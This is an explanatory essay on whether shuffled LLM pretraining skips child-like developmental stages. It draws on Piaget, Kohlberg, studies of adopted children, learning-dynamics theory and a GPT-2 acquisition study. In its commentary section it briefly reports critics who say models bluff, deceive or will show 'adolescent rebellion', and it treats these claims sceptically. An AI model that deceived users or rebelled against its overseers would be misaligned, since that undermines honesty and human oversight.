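# Do Language Models Skip Developmental Stages? The Comparison with Childhood and the Evidence on Staged Training

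## What is the claim that pretraining skips stages of development?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers make one mainly by pretraining, the first and longest part of training, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection taken mostly from the web. Some critics compare this with how children develop. Children hear short, simple sentences for years before they read newspapers, while a model trains on nursery rhymes and patent filings in the same batch. The critics conclude that pretraining skips the stages of development, and that the finished model lacks something it would have gained by learning in stages.

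That conclusion conflates several claims that imply different defects and require different evidence. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what happens in pretraining.

### How pretraining works

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network takes a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The training program then looks up which token really came next and computes a penalty, the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. Averaged over a text of N tokens, the loss is

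L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t. If the network gave the correct token a probability of 0.9, the loss at that position is about 0.1; if it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. After each batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that batch. Nobody tells the network what a noun is, or that Paris is in France. It picks up such things to the extent that they improve its predictions.

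Developers normally shuffle the text so that each batch is a small random sample of the whole collection. On average, the correction from each batch then moves the network towards better prediction of the whole collection. A network trained on all the chemistry first and all the poetry afterwards would get worse at predicting chemistry as it learned poetry, which researchers call forgetting. There is so much text that developers use most of it only once, though they often repeat sources they think valuable. Shorter phases of training follow, including midtraining, which uses more high-quality or specialised data, and post-training, which turns the predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Developers choose the order of these phases, but they don't base it on child development.

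### What a child hears, and when

In *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, the computer scientist Alona Fyshe (2025) likens shuffled pretraining to sitting a baby in front of a browser that opens random web pages all day. The first page could as easily be a technical manual as a children's story. A real infant hears a lot of child-directed speech, the simplified speech that adults use with young children. According to Fyshe, this speech in Western cultures has shorter and simpler sentences, clearer words, a sing-song tone and exaggerated facial expressions. Adults also choose what to talk about, starting with toys, food and whatever is in view, and leaving subjects such as geopolitics until the child is older.

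Models and children differ in the amount of language they receive as well as its order. Fyshe puts the training text at more than a trillion words, a thousand times what a typical thirteen-year-old has encountered. That ratio is probably an underestimate. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) puts the number of words a child hears by the age of five at roughly 50 million. At that rate a thirteen-year-old would have heard about 130 million, and a trillion words would be nearly eight thousand times as many.

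A web collection leaves out most conversation and a great many books, and it includes children's stories, school worksheets and pages that children wrote. Critics often overstate the premise, writing as if a model had trained on everything that adults ever wrote and nothing else. Outsiders cannot measure the mixture in the leading models because, as *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) notes, their developers generally keep the data closed. But child-directed speech must be rare in any such mixture, because hardly anyone writes it down. Researchers have trained some small models on 4.3 million words from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children. In a trillion-word collection, a set of that size would make up about four words in every million.

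Shuffling also spreads whatever simple text the data contains evenly over the training run. "Skipping" is therefore a loose word, because the model is trained on simple text, but mixed in with harder text throughout the run rather than before it.

### From Turing's child machine to the present complaint

The comparison with childhood is older than language models. Alan Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation, and ended the same paper by discussing how to build a machine that could play it. He estimated that programming one by hand would take about sixty people fifty years, at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day. He attributed the adult mind to its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that one would not call education. He therefore suggested writing a program for a child's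 mind and educating it.

Turing hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. Turing compared this search with evolution, matching the machine's structure to hereditary material and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He considered teaching by rewards and punishments, but thought the teacher would also need a language, because a pupil with no other source of information can learn no more than the number of rewards and punishments allows. He had tried teaching one child machine, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

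Turing proposed educating a machine to save labour. He did not require the education to pass through fixed stages, or suggest that a machine that reached adult competence another way would be defective. Present practice is closer to his proposal than critics usually acknowledge, since a network starts nearly blank, with random weights, and gets nearly everything else by learning. But pretraining leaves out the teacher, and a trillion words in random order resemble what Turing called "other experience" more than they resemble an education.

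Two recent commentaries claim that pretraining skips stages of development. *Raise a child, not a god*, a 2025 column in the Manila Bulletin, starts from Turing's child machines and complains that developers "mint" adult systems and then act surprised when these hallucinate, bluff or break under pressure. It calls pretraining with a little reinforcement added "cramming, not education" and proposes a staged syllabus, with tasks of rising difficulty, tests of competence along the way, and practice on known weaknesses. *AIs Need To Learn Like Toddlers And Not Skip The Steps*, a blog commentary, goes further. It invokes Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist of child development, argues that developers have skipped the path of learning that makes people human, and predicts the result: "Adolescent rebellion is a likely outcome without a pre-adolescent foundation." This prediction relies on using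 "adolescent" in two senses. The writer holds that today's systems are still toddlers, yet labels their deceptions and inventions adolescent behaviour, and then expects them to do whatever else adolescents do, without explaining how a lack of text for toddlers would cause it.

Some researchers use the comparison more carefully. In *Teaching Language Models to Grow Up*, Shah traces many safety problems to gaps between how models generalise and how people acquire concepts over time. Shah argues that models that track human development would let researchers design curricula (in this literature, deliberate orderings of training data, usually from easy to hard) that steer them earlier. The psychologist Alison Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, uses the stories of a digital child, a golem and a pot of stone soup to explain what AI still cannot do.

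In 2026, essays on an internet forum about AI safety extended the complaint to moral development. One essayist wants pretraining to introduce moral ideas in a fixed sequence: first basic categories such as harm and trust, then patterns that recur across cases, then conflicts between norms, and last a stable sense of what kind of agent the model is. The forum's moderators attached a notice that the piece did not quite meet their bar for new users. Another essayist draws on attachment theory, the study of the bond between infant and caregiver, and would have developers give a model its character soon after pretraining, then have it break and repair trust within its training texts. In July 2026 that writer registered a plan for an experiment, but reports no result. Both essays are useful as clear statements of a position, but neither tests it.

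### Four different claims

Read side by side, these writings make at least four claims. A person can hold any one of them and reject the rest.

(a) *The data lack childhood material.* This is a complaint about content. If it is right, models should have gaps in whatever child-directed speech and children's own language contain that adult prose does not, and adding that material at any point in training should close them. There is some evidence of a narrow gap. *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (2025) compares German children's written stories about a series of pictures with stories that models produced from the same pictures. The models copied some of the children's vocabulary patterns, but differed from them in words, syntax and meaning, and handled the context of the story poorly. The researchers attribute part of this to the scarcity of text by children.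 They also suspect that the models treat each picture in isolation, which is unrelated to childhood. A model that cannot write like an eight-year-old may still write well like an adult, so this result is weak evidence of any wider damage.

(b) *The material comes in the wrong order.* Only this claim is strictly about skipping stages. It is a claim of path dependence, and it holds that a network trained on data in a child's order would end up different from one trained on the same data shuffled. The shuffled network would have a poor foundation because it would learn abstract language before the concrete notions that such language depends on, and would rely on surface patterns instead. The expected result is brittle behaviour on unfamiliar problems, much as the Manila Bulletin columnist describes. Adding more children's texts would not fix this if they were also shuffled. A fair test has to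 use the same texts in the same amounts and change only their order. Many proposals for "raising" a model change both the content and the order, so the success of one would not distinguish (a) from (b).

(c) *The learner does not mature as it learns.* A child's brain, memory and attention all grow while the child learns to speak, but developers usually fix a network's size before training starts. If this difference matters, reordering the training text would not make up for it. A network that starts small, or with a short memory, and grows during training should then do better than one that has its full capacity throughout, even if both are trained on the same text in the same order.

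(d) *Values and character form too late.* Developers mostly shape a model's conduct after pretraining, when its knowledge and language habits are already in place. The forum essayists infer that the good conduct is superficial. They predict that the model will behave well on ordinary requests but fail under pressure, or lose its good conduct after further training. This claim relies on the comparison with childhood much less than its supporters suggest. A developer could put texts about honesty into early pretraining without any sequence of stages, and researchers have begun to test the timing of safety data this way. If early placement helped, it would support (d) but leave open whether models have to learn moral ideas in the order children do.

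### Worse, slower, or merely different

Writers can also use each claim to make any of three criticisms, and they switch between them. The first is that the finished model performs some task worse than it otherwise would. The second is that the model uses data inefficiently, needing far more text even if it ends up just as good. The third is that the model differs from a human being in how it learns or how it works internally, whatever its scores.

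Fyshe's essay makes all three claims. On performance, she suggests that models need guardrails against offensive language partly because they learned language outside the cultural setting in which babies learn it, and that they sometimes rely on memorisation where reasoning is wanted. On efficiency, she hopes that more human training would take less computing power. On likeness, she reports that babies' first words include "mommy" and "hi", while models first master frequent words such as "on" and "his". She says only that "perhaps" these differences are linked to training, and the claim should stay that tentative. Models could learn their first words in a different order from babies and still end up with the same vocabulary as adults.

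The efficiency criticism has the strongest numerical support. According to *A retrospective analysis*, several studies find that children process syntax much as adults do by about five, after those 50 million words. Models trained on 100 million words or fewer do not consistently reach human level on any of the syntax benchmarks reviewed. BLiMP, a minimal-pair test, measures whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one, and the best system trained on 10 million words did so in 81 per cent of pairs. The gap is real, but the child also had eyes, hands, people who answered back, and a brain with an evolutionary history, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap, if any, comes from the order of the words.

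The evidence on whether language models develop like children is mixed. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work on checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at successive points in training. In that work, the model's internal activity first matched language features found in children's brains and only later matched those found in adults'. If the finding holds up, a model can follow part of a human trajectory without anyone arranging its training data, which would count against the claim that models lack that trajectory.

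### Byrnes's objection: the child brings the drives

All four claims treat childhood mainly as something that happens to a learner. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, challenged that assumption in a forum exchange with Scott Viteri. Viteri had argued in his post *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and procedure matter more than the underlying machinery, and asked readers to imagine an AI with a childhood like a human one in all relevant ways. Byrnes replied that one could raise a rock in a loving family, and it would just sit there. When Viteri objected that a rock is not an AI, Byrnes proposed a chess program in a body that wanders around the house until it finds a board, then plays against itself for ten years. Although it would live in the same home as the children, it would have nothing like their childhood.

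Byrnes argues that a child's development depends on motives the child already has. He says children play with one another because they have a drive to play, as many other animals do, and mostly not because an adult makes them. A hungry child says "I'm hungry" because it is hungry, whereas a network that only predicts text produces those words where people would be likely to say them. He adds that people who have never met a language can create one, and gives Nicaraguan Sign Language as an example. The order of linguistic input can't explain this, because those people had no such input.

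Viteri conceded that the programmer has to put something in, and the post now includes Byrnes's challenge in an addendum that credits Byrnes. But Viteri thinks the programmer can shape the system lightly, by designing the loop in which it acts and observes, without writing human values into it by hand.

Byrnes's argument challenges claim (b) most, although he was not discussing curricula. If children partly choose what they attend to, whom they talk to and what they try next, then the order of their experience is partly a product of their development. A staged curriculum for a network that only predicts would copy the record of that development but leave out what drove it. Byrnes's views also challenge claim (d), which pictures parents patiently forming a character. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he endorses the view that genes predict personality to a significant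 degree and that, abuse and neglect aside, it depends little on how parents raise a child. He still thinks people acquire their goals during their lives, through reinforcement learning (learning from reward), rather than being born with them.

A network with random weights has no such inheritance, so whatever evolution gave the child must come from the network's design or its training. In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro therefore propose that training is better understood as very fast evolution driven by data than as learning. Turing had separated the two. He compared evolution to the experimenter's search from one design of child machine to the next, and treated learning as what each machine did under instruction. If van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro are right, a child's timetable is a poor standard for pretraining, which would have to supply what the child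 inherits as well as what the child learns. The order of text may still matter to a network, but the fact that children develop in an order is not enough to show that it does.

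## What is a developmental stage, and why would stages have to come in order?

Psychologists use "stage" in a loose sense and a strict one. Loosely, a stage is a period of childhood with something typical about it, such as the months when a toddler refuses most requests. The critics of pretraining need the strict sense, because only that sense gives a reason why a learner can't skip a stage. Lumen Learning's *Cognitive Development*, a textbook chapter on Jean Piaget, lists four features of strict stages: they always come in the same order, no child skips one, each is a significant transformation of the one before, and each later stage incorporates the earlier ones. Winstanley (2022), in *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages*, explains that children can't skip a stage, however quickly they go through the sequence, because each stage is a prerequisite for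 those that follow.

### Piaget's stages and the glass of juice

Piaget's best-known scheme has four stages. In the psychologist Robert Siegler's summary, reproduced in an online Penn State textbook, a stage is a period when children reason similarly about many problems that look different. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about two, infants think by perceiving and acting, and gradually learn that an object still exists when they can't see it. In the preoperational stage, from two to six or seven, children can use words and images to stand for things, but tend to judge by one striking feature. In the concrete operational stage, they reason logically about things they can see or handle. In the formal operational stage, from about twelve, they can reason about abstractions, such as different conceptions of justice, an example from the psychologist Daniel Willingham.

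Piaget's most famous task separates the preoperational child from the concrete operational one. An experimenter shows a child two identical glasses holding the same amount of juice, and the child agrees that they are equal. While the child watches, the experimenter pours the juice from one glass into a taller, narrower one, then asks whether one glass now has more. A four-year-old typically points to the tall glass because the juice comes up higher. An eight-year-old says the amounts are the same and can explain that nobody added any juice, that it could be poured back, and that the new glass is taller but also thinner. Piaget called this understanding conservation. He thought the older child had acquired a general mental structure that the younger child lacked, a set of operations the child could run forwards and backwards in the mind.

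Children don't master all the tasks that depend on a structure at about the same time, as they should if the structure is general. Winstanley describes a regular delay, in which children grasp that the amount of matter stays the same before they grasp this for weight, and for weight before volume, although in theory one structure is enough for all three. Piaget called such delays horizontal décalage, and in 1968 he explained them by the "resistance of the objects" to being understood. Winstanley notes that this doesn't explain how objects resist. The timing also depends on culture. In a comparison from 1975 that Winstanley cites, Inuit and Aboriginal Australian children acquired spatial concepts faster than Ebrié children from farming communities in Ivory Coast, who were generally faster with conservation.

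### Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended Piaget's approach to morality. He told people short stories about moral conflicts and asked what the characters should do. In the best-known story, Heinz's wife is dying, and he must decide whether to steal a drug that might save her because he can't afford it. Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave and largely disregarded their verdicts. At his first stage, people reason from punishment (Heinz will go to prison), and at the second, from self-interest and fair exchange. At the third, they appeal to what a good husband would do, and at the fourth, to law and social order. At the fifth, they treat laws as agreements that a society can revise, and at the sixth, they reason from universal principles such as the value of a life. Kohlberg held that people move through these stages in order, with each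 stage resolving conflicts that the previous one could not.

Kohlberg's sequence is the closest theory in psychology to the forum essayist's plan to introduce moral ideas to a language model in a fixed order. Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, suggested that Kohlberg's stages were primarily "aesthetic", meaning that they evoke an image without referring to anything definite. A child's score was not meant to predict the child's behavior, and the theory apparently did not predict that most children would go through all the stages. Because the theory is about how people justify moral choices, it gives little support to a plan for making a language model behave well.

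### Objections from within psychology

Some of the evidence against Piaget came from infants who seemed to understand things earlier than his stages allowed. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon and colleagues showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth on a hinge like a drawbridge. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters put a box behind the screen. In one version the screen stopped when it reached the box, and in the other it kept going through the space where the hidden box should have been. The infants looked longer at the impossible version, although they had already seen that full swing many times. This suggests that they expected the hidden box to be there. Piaget had tested whether infants would search for a hidden object, which they start to do several months later. Sceptics reply that longer looking may reflect something simpler than a concept of a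 lasting object, and psychologists still disagree about when infants have that concept. But the age at which a stage appears clearly depends a good deal on the test.

Siegler's objection concerns children who are still learning. A child asked to add 3 and 5 may count on fingers, then count up from the larger number on the next problem, and simply remember the answer on another. Macmillan's *The overlapping-waves model* summarises his account, in which children of any one age use several strategies, rely more on the advanced ones with age and experience, and discover new ones along the way. Science News' *Learning in Waves* reports his explanation of why development looked so convincingly like a staircase. Traditional experimenters filtered out the variation between attempts to find the typical strategy at each age, and those strategies do look like steps when plotted against age.

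Old ways of thinking can also outlast childhood. Deans for Impact (2016) cite a study in which adults took longer to verify scientific facts that clashed with an early misconception, such as the fact that the earth goes round the sun, than facts that did not. If a new stage really transformed the one before, the old idea should not remain to interfere.

Esther Thelen and Linda Smith went further and questioned whether stages describe anything inside the child. In their dynamic-systems account, a behaviour emerges from the body, the task, the surroundings and what the child did a moment ago, and a small change in any of these can make it appear or disappear. For example, newborns held upright make stepping movements, which usually disappear after about two months. When Thelen and colleagues held infants in water up to the chest, which made their legs lighter, the stepping increased again.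 The infants had put on fat faster than muscle, so the stepping had disappeared largely because their legs had become too heavy to lift, and not because the maturing brain had suppressed the reflex, which was the standard explanation.

Some fairly regular sequences survive these objections. Most children fail the juice task before they pass it, and say single words before they say sentences. The case for a general structure underlying each stage is much weaker. Brainerd seems right that Piaget's stages are acceptable as descriptions but not as explanations. Saying that a child fails the juice task because she is preoperational only repeats that she fails tasks of that kind, unless someone can measure the cause separately from the behaviour. The prediction that models will rebel because they are adolescents has the same problem. Winstanley, who is more sympathetic to Piaget, argues that a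 fixed sequence in theory is compatible with variable performance in practice if the boundaries between stages are fuzzy. Even this defence gives up the sharp boundaries that make "skipping" a stage easy to picture.

Theories that extend stages into adulthood have even weaker support. In *Are Adult Developmental Stages Real?*, the blogger srconstantin (2017) asks whether observers can detect the stages reliably, and whether people advance with age, avoid skipping stages, and reach each one at the predicted age. Most of the theories don't appear to meet these criteria, srconstantin concludes.

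### Three reasons why an order might be fixed

Suppose children everywhere acquire skill A before skill B. Piaget took this kind of fixed sequence as his main evidence that stages exist, and many psychologists inferred that genes must control it. The sequence could have at least three causes, which have different implications for a neural network.

*Maturation.* The body and brain may have to grow before B is possible. OpenEdMB's *Neo-Piagetians*, a textbook chapter on Piaget's successors, describes their view that a small working memory limits what young children can learn. Working memory improves as the brain matures, partly because insulation grows around nerve fibres (myelination) in waves from birth to adolescence. The linguist Eric Lenneberg similarly thought that children start combining words because a capacity for grammar matures.

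One stage may come before another because the learner's input changes over time. Schools teach letters before essays, and parents talk to their children about pets before they talk about money. The way people speak can also affect the order. Children learning English produce many nouns before they produce many verbs, and *Tailoring the Input to Children's Needs* points out that nouns are more frequent in short utterances and at the ends of longer ones, where they are easier to pick out.

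A may be a prerequisite for B. In Brainerd's example, multiplying whole numbers is repeated addition, so nobody multiplies before learning to add, and nobody differentiates a polynomial before learning to multiply. The order is the same in every culture, though nobody attributes it to genes that switch on in turn. Brainerd called these measurement sequences, because any valid test of the later skill also tests the earlier one. He thought that many of Piaget's sequences were of this type. For instance, a child must be able to match two rows of counters before understanding that they still match when one row is spread out. In a weaker form of dependence, A only makes B much easier to learn. Knowing the nouns in a sentence helps a child work out the verb, for example, though children do learn a few verbs without that help.

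Maturation can't apply to a network of fixed size, which has the same number of weights and layers throughout training. Developers usually make the weight changes smaller as training goes on, and sometimes lengthen the passages the network can process at once, but these scheduled changes don't add neural machinery the way a growing brain is supposed to. Elissa Newport and Jeffrey Elman each proposed that immaturity helps a learner, but their proposals support claim (c), about the learner, not claim (b), about the order of the text.

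The other two causes could apply to such a network. A developer can use a curriculum to change the input over time. And if one skill depends on another, the dependence may hold for any learner with roughly the same task. If prerequisites explain the order, a network might go through it without a curriculum. So it matters a great deal which cause produces the order in children, but in an ordinary child all three operate together.

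### Preschoolers who started English late

Researchers can take maturation out of the comparison by studying children adopted from abroad. A four-year-old who arrives in the United States from China has to learn English from the beginning, but with a four-year-old's brain. In *Starting Over*, Snedeker, Geren and Shafto (2007) followed 27 such children, adopted between the ages of two years seven months and five years six months, with an average age of four. They had been in the country for 3 to 16 months at the first session. Each child took part in one to five sessions, giving 69 sets of data in all.

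Parents filled in a standard inventory with a checklist of 680 words and 37 questions about the grammar of the child's sentences. They also recorded an hour of play with a standard set of toys. The researchers matched each report with one for an American infant whose vocabulary was the same size to within 7 per cent. These infants were just over two years old on average. Parents' reports can be unreliable, but the vocabulary they reported correlated well (0.74) with the number of different words in the recordings. The adoptees were clearly more mature than the infants, passing 89 per cent of a set of milestones that typically coincide with early language, against 53 per cent for the infants.

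The older children repeated the infant pattern, although they should have started with a more balanced vocabulary and fuller sentences if immaturity is what keeps infants to short strings of nouns. Nouns dominated at first, verbs and function words (such as "the" and "of") took a growing share as vocabulary grew, and the children gradually added the missing word endings. The number of English words a child knew predicted all of this, and age at arrival did not reliably improve the prediction. The table shows how much of the variation between the adopted children each factor explained at their first sessions, according to Snedeker and colleagues.

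| Measure | Explained by vocabulary size | Added by age at arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Share of nouns | 31% | 5% |
| Share of verbs | 39% | under 1% |
| Share of function words | 43% | 7% |
| Complexity of sentences | 67% | 2% |

The adoptees also did not differ reliably from the infants on any of these measures, though with so few children the study could have missed a small difference. The researchers calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a group effect as large as the effect of vocabulary, but would have detected a much smaller one only about half the time.

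Age did affect speed. After three months in the country, the preschoolers knew about as many English words as a typical two-year-old who has been talking for a year, so at first they learned roughly four times as fast as infants.

This study missed the start of English learning, because the average child had been in the country for nearly eight months before the first session. Snedeker, Geren and Shafto (2012), in *Disentangling the effects of cognitive development and linguistic expertise*, therefore enrolled preschoolers within a month of arrival and compared them with children adopted as infants. Nine preschoolers and fourteen infants completed the year. Most of the preschoolers could reportedly produce sentences of four or five words in their birth language, but they still spoke mainly in single words for a short period in English. Both groups combined words occasionally once they knew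 about 50 to 100 words, and frequently at about 150 to 300. Limited memory or articulation is unlikely to explain one-word English in children who already spoke in sentences in another language.

The exceptions were words about the past and future, such as "yesterday" and "tomorrow", and adjectives for behaviour and inner states. The preschoolers learned these at an earlier point in their vocabulary growth than the infants did. The two groups didn't differ in this way on colour words or words such as "night" and "morning". Infants may be too immature to grasp the harder words, or the older children may have already learned equivalents in another language. The study can't separate these explanations, so maturation may still control when children learn some abstract words. Both studies mainly measured the words children say. According to *Production Is Only Half the Story*, some classic work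 suggests that the preference for nouns may be weaker in the words children understand.

The studies control for maturation much better than they separate the other two causes. The adoptees heard child-directed speech in daily routines, as infants do, so their similar progress could partly reflect similar input. But the children did not learn words in the order they heard them. Adults speak to small children in whole sentences, with verbs and function words from the first day, yet the children began mostly with nouns.

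The researchers favour an explanation based on prerequisites and cite supporting experiments on adults. Lila Gleitman and colleagues asked adults to identify words from the settings in which parents had used them. From the setting alone, the adults could identify only concrete nouns. When they also had information about the surrounding language, they could identify verbs as well. Adults already have the concepts of giving and thinking, so they missed the verbs in the first condition because they lacked the rest of the sentence. On this account, the order comes from learning itself, because beginners of any age start with nouns, the words they can learn without knowing the others.

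### What the comparison with childhood still needs

These findings count against shuffled pretraining only if the order is necessary. The adoptee studies give some evidence that it is for early vocabulary. But if later abilities depend on earlier ones, it is hard to argue that a model with the later abilities skipped a stage. If multiplication requires addition, a model that can multiply has not skipped addition, whatever order its data came in. In Piaget's theory, no mind can reach formal operations without the earlier stages, so anyone who cites him to claim that models skip stages has to argue that their adult abilities are not what they seem. That requires testing the abilities, not just describing the training data.

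For shuffling to matter, the order would also have to come from outside the learner. The adoptees' parents did not wait for the children to learn nouns before using verbs. The children found the parts they could learn in ordinary household talk by themselves. If a network does the same with mixed text, shuffling the text does no harm. This argument is limited because household talk is simple and mostly about what is happening in the room. A learner given only difficult text, such as patent filings, might find no easy part to start from, but text collected from the web is not uniformly difficult.

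Finally, the critics' argument requires that learning things out of order does lasting harm. According to Free Psychotherapy Books' *Learning, Development, and Education*, Piaget thought that a child who is taught something before being ready learns only a specific response, which is unstable, does not generalise and will probably soon disappear. This closely resembles the complaint that models are brittle, but the child has mostly wasted effort, since the same lesson can succeed a year later. A shuffled training run also keeps returning to hard material after the network has learned easier things. To argue that the damage is permanent, the critics need something closer to a critical period, a limited early time in which an experience must occur to have its normal effect. Snedeker and colleagues treat such a period for language as confirmed, but Scientific American's *Why Don't Babies Talk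 Like Adults?* reports that nobody knows exactly when it occurs or why it ends, and that some experts doubt it exists.

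## Do models go through stages when their data are shuffled?

Networks trained on shuffled data still learn some things long before others, and separate networks often learn them in a similar order. If that order is what the critics want, then models have "skipped" stages only in the sense that nobody imposed them from outside. The evidence on whether the order resembles a child's is much more mixed.

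### How an order arises from unordered data

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a network simple enough to solve exactly. It takes an item, such as a canary, and predicts the item's properties, such as flying or having petals. It has two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, and its prediction for an input x is

ŷ = W₂W₁x

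This is a linear network, without the nonlinear steps that let ordinary networks represent complicated functions. After each item, gradient descent changes the weights slightly to reduce the squared error of the prediction. The items come in random order, and the weights change noticeably only after many items. Learning therefore depends on the average pattern in the whole collection, not on the order of the items.

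Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits that average into separate patterns. In a small example from the paper, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One pattern separates the animals, which can move, from the plants, which have roots. Another separates the canary from the salmon, and a third separates the oak from the rose. Each pattern has a strength, s, which reflects how much of the data it accounts for. The animal–plant pattern is stronger than the other two because it helps predict the properties of all four items.

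Let a be the amount of a pattern that the network has learned. It starts at a small value a₀, because the initial weights are small, and rises towards s. Its growth follows

da/dt = (2/τ) · a · (s − a)

where τ is a constant that depends on the size of the weight changes. The factor (s − a) is the error that remains. The factor a appears because there are two layers. Gradient descent corrects each layer in proportion to the weights in the other, so when both are close to zero, neither moves much. Growth is slow at first, speeds up as the weights grow, and levels off as the error disappears. The solution is

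a(t) = sE / (E − 1 + s/a₀), where E = exp(2st/τ)

Setting a = s/2 and rearranging gives the time at which the network has learned half of the pattern:

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.01, a pattern of strength 4 reaches the halfway point at ln(399)/8, or about 0.75. A pattern of strength 1 reaches it at ln(99)/2, or about 2.3. By the time the network has learned 90 per cent of the strong pattern, it has learned only 7 per cent of the weak one. On a graph this looks like one step followed by another, although the mixture of examples never changed.

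In data with the structure of a family tree, broad distinctions are stronger than fine ones. The network therefore learns to separate animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and individual kinds last. Saxe and colleagues point out that children also generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones. This order depends on the network having two layers. In a network with only one, the factor a drops out of the equation, and the network is halfway through learning every pattern at about 0.7, whatever the pattern's strength.

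The two-layer network also makes a mistake that looks childlike. When it has learned what animals have in common but not how canaries differ from salmon, it increasingly predicts that salmon can fly. The prediction weakens once the network learns that difference. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children who believe that worms have bones, a belief they can't have learned from experience. They also prove that a one-layer network never makes such errors.

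This network learns patterns in a fixed order, but it learns each one independently of the others, because the equation for each pattern contains only that pattern's own strength and starting value. If one removed the animal–plant distinction from the data and changed nothing else, the network would learn to tell canaries from salmon at exactly the same time. A fixed order can therefore arise because some patterns are stronger in the data than others, which is a fourth possible cause alongside maturation, changing input and prerequisites. Where this is the cause, presenting the easy material first does not prepare the learner for the harder material.

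The analysis assumes a linear network and nearly uncorrelated inputs. A language model is nonlinear, and the words in its training text are heavily correlated, so the formula can't predict when a real model will learn relative clauses. But an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), found that linear networks improve rapidly after long plateaus, much as nonlinear networks do in simulations.

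More generally, networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) and *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose and colleagues, 2024) describe this bias in terms of the statistics of the data, with networks learning simple ones first. In a language model, a simple statistic would be how often each word occurs, and a more complex one would be which word tends to follow a particular pair. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a more recent review of this work, cites evidence that language models learn short word sequences before longer ones. It also warns that researchers often don't define "simple" precisely, and that a measure of how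 complex a function is doesn't show how hard a task such as translation is.

### Forty-eight models and fifty-four children

The most direct comparison with children is still an early study, *Language acquisition* (Evanson, Lakretz and King, 2023). The researchers trained 48 copies of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on 181 megabytes of Wikipedia text. Each copy had its own seed, which set its starting weights and how the text was shuffled. Every 100 training steps, they gave each copy 96 minimal-pair tests, mostly of grammar. By the end of training, all 48 copies scored above chance on 64 of the tests. A larger GPT-2 that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text scored above chance on 93.

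For each of the 64 tests, the researchers counted the steps a model took to reach 90 per cent of its final accuracy, then ranked the tests from earliest to latest. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.743, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order. They also scrambled the rankings 1,000 times, and the average correlation was lower each time. So the 48 runs followed a similar sequence, although each had seen the text in a different random order.

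The data on children came from a study that Friedmann and colleagues published in 2021. It covered 54 Hebrew speakers aged 18 to 71 months. The researchers recorded each child at home, for about 150 utterances on average, and noted which of 11 constructions appeared. They grouped the constructions into three stages. Evanson and colleagues found only one construction in each stage that they could match to a test for the models:

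| Stage | What the children had to produce | What the models had to get right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple sentences with the subject first | Agreement of subject and verb in simple sentences |
| 2 | Questions with words such as "what" | Agreement in questions |
| 3 | Relative clauses ("the boy that I saw") | Agreement across a relative clause |

Of the 48 models, 46 learned the three items in the same order as the children. Three items can come in six orders, so about eight models would have matched by chance.

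This similarity is real but narrow, because it rests on only three syntactic constructions. The children had to use each construction in their own speech, while the models only had to give the correct sentence a higher probability. The models also seem to have passed the hardest test partly by a shortcut. In "the cat of the lady is hungry", both nouns are singular, so a model can choose the right verb by matching it to the nearer noun. When the nouns differ in number, the model has to identify the subject. On those sentences, the models never scored above chance in stage three and barely reached chance in stage two. The larger GPT-2 scored above 75 per cent, so more training text may fix the problem. But for these 48 models, success at the third stage did not mean they had learned the syntax of relative clauses.

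Other parts of the sequence do not resemble the order in which children learn. In the ranking of all 64 tests, agreement in a simple sentence was among the last to appear, and a long-distance question that should be much harder was among the first. Evanson and colleagues suspect that their measure is responsible, because when a model's final accuracy on a test is barely above chance, random variation can take it to 90 per cent of that figure very early. Their comparison with the children used a fixed threshold of 55 per cent accuracy, and simple sentences then came first. They also could not tell whether the models learned simple constructions earlier because those constructions are simpler or because they are more common in text.

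### Why learning in parallel is not a stage sequence

Evanson and colleagues also asked whether the models learned their skills in sequence, mastering the simpler ones before a complex one began to improve, or in parallel, with all the skills improving from the start at different speeds. They divided the tests into early, middle and late groups. In all three groups, 95 per cent of the tests were improving within the first 300 steps, and the groups then improved at clearly different rates, so the researchers concluded that the models learned in parallel.

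A learner of either type can reach 80 per cent on simple sentences in March and on relative clauses in June. Anyone who checks only whether the learner has passed that mark will record two stages in both cases. The staircase that Siegler criticised came from a similar loss of detail. A strict stage theory also requires the learner to master the earlier skill before making progress on the later one. A model that gets better at relative clauses while it is still poor at simple sentences doesn't meet that requirement.

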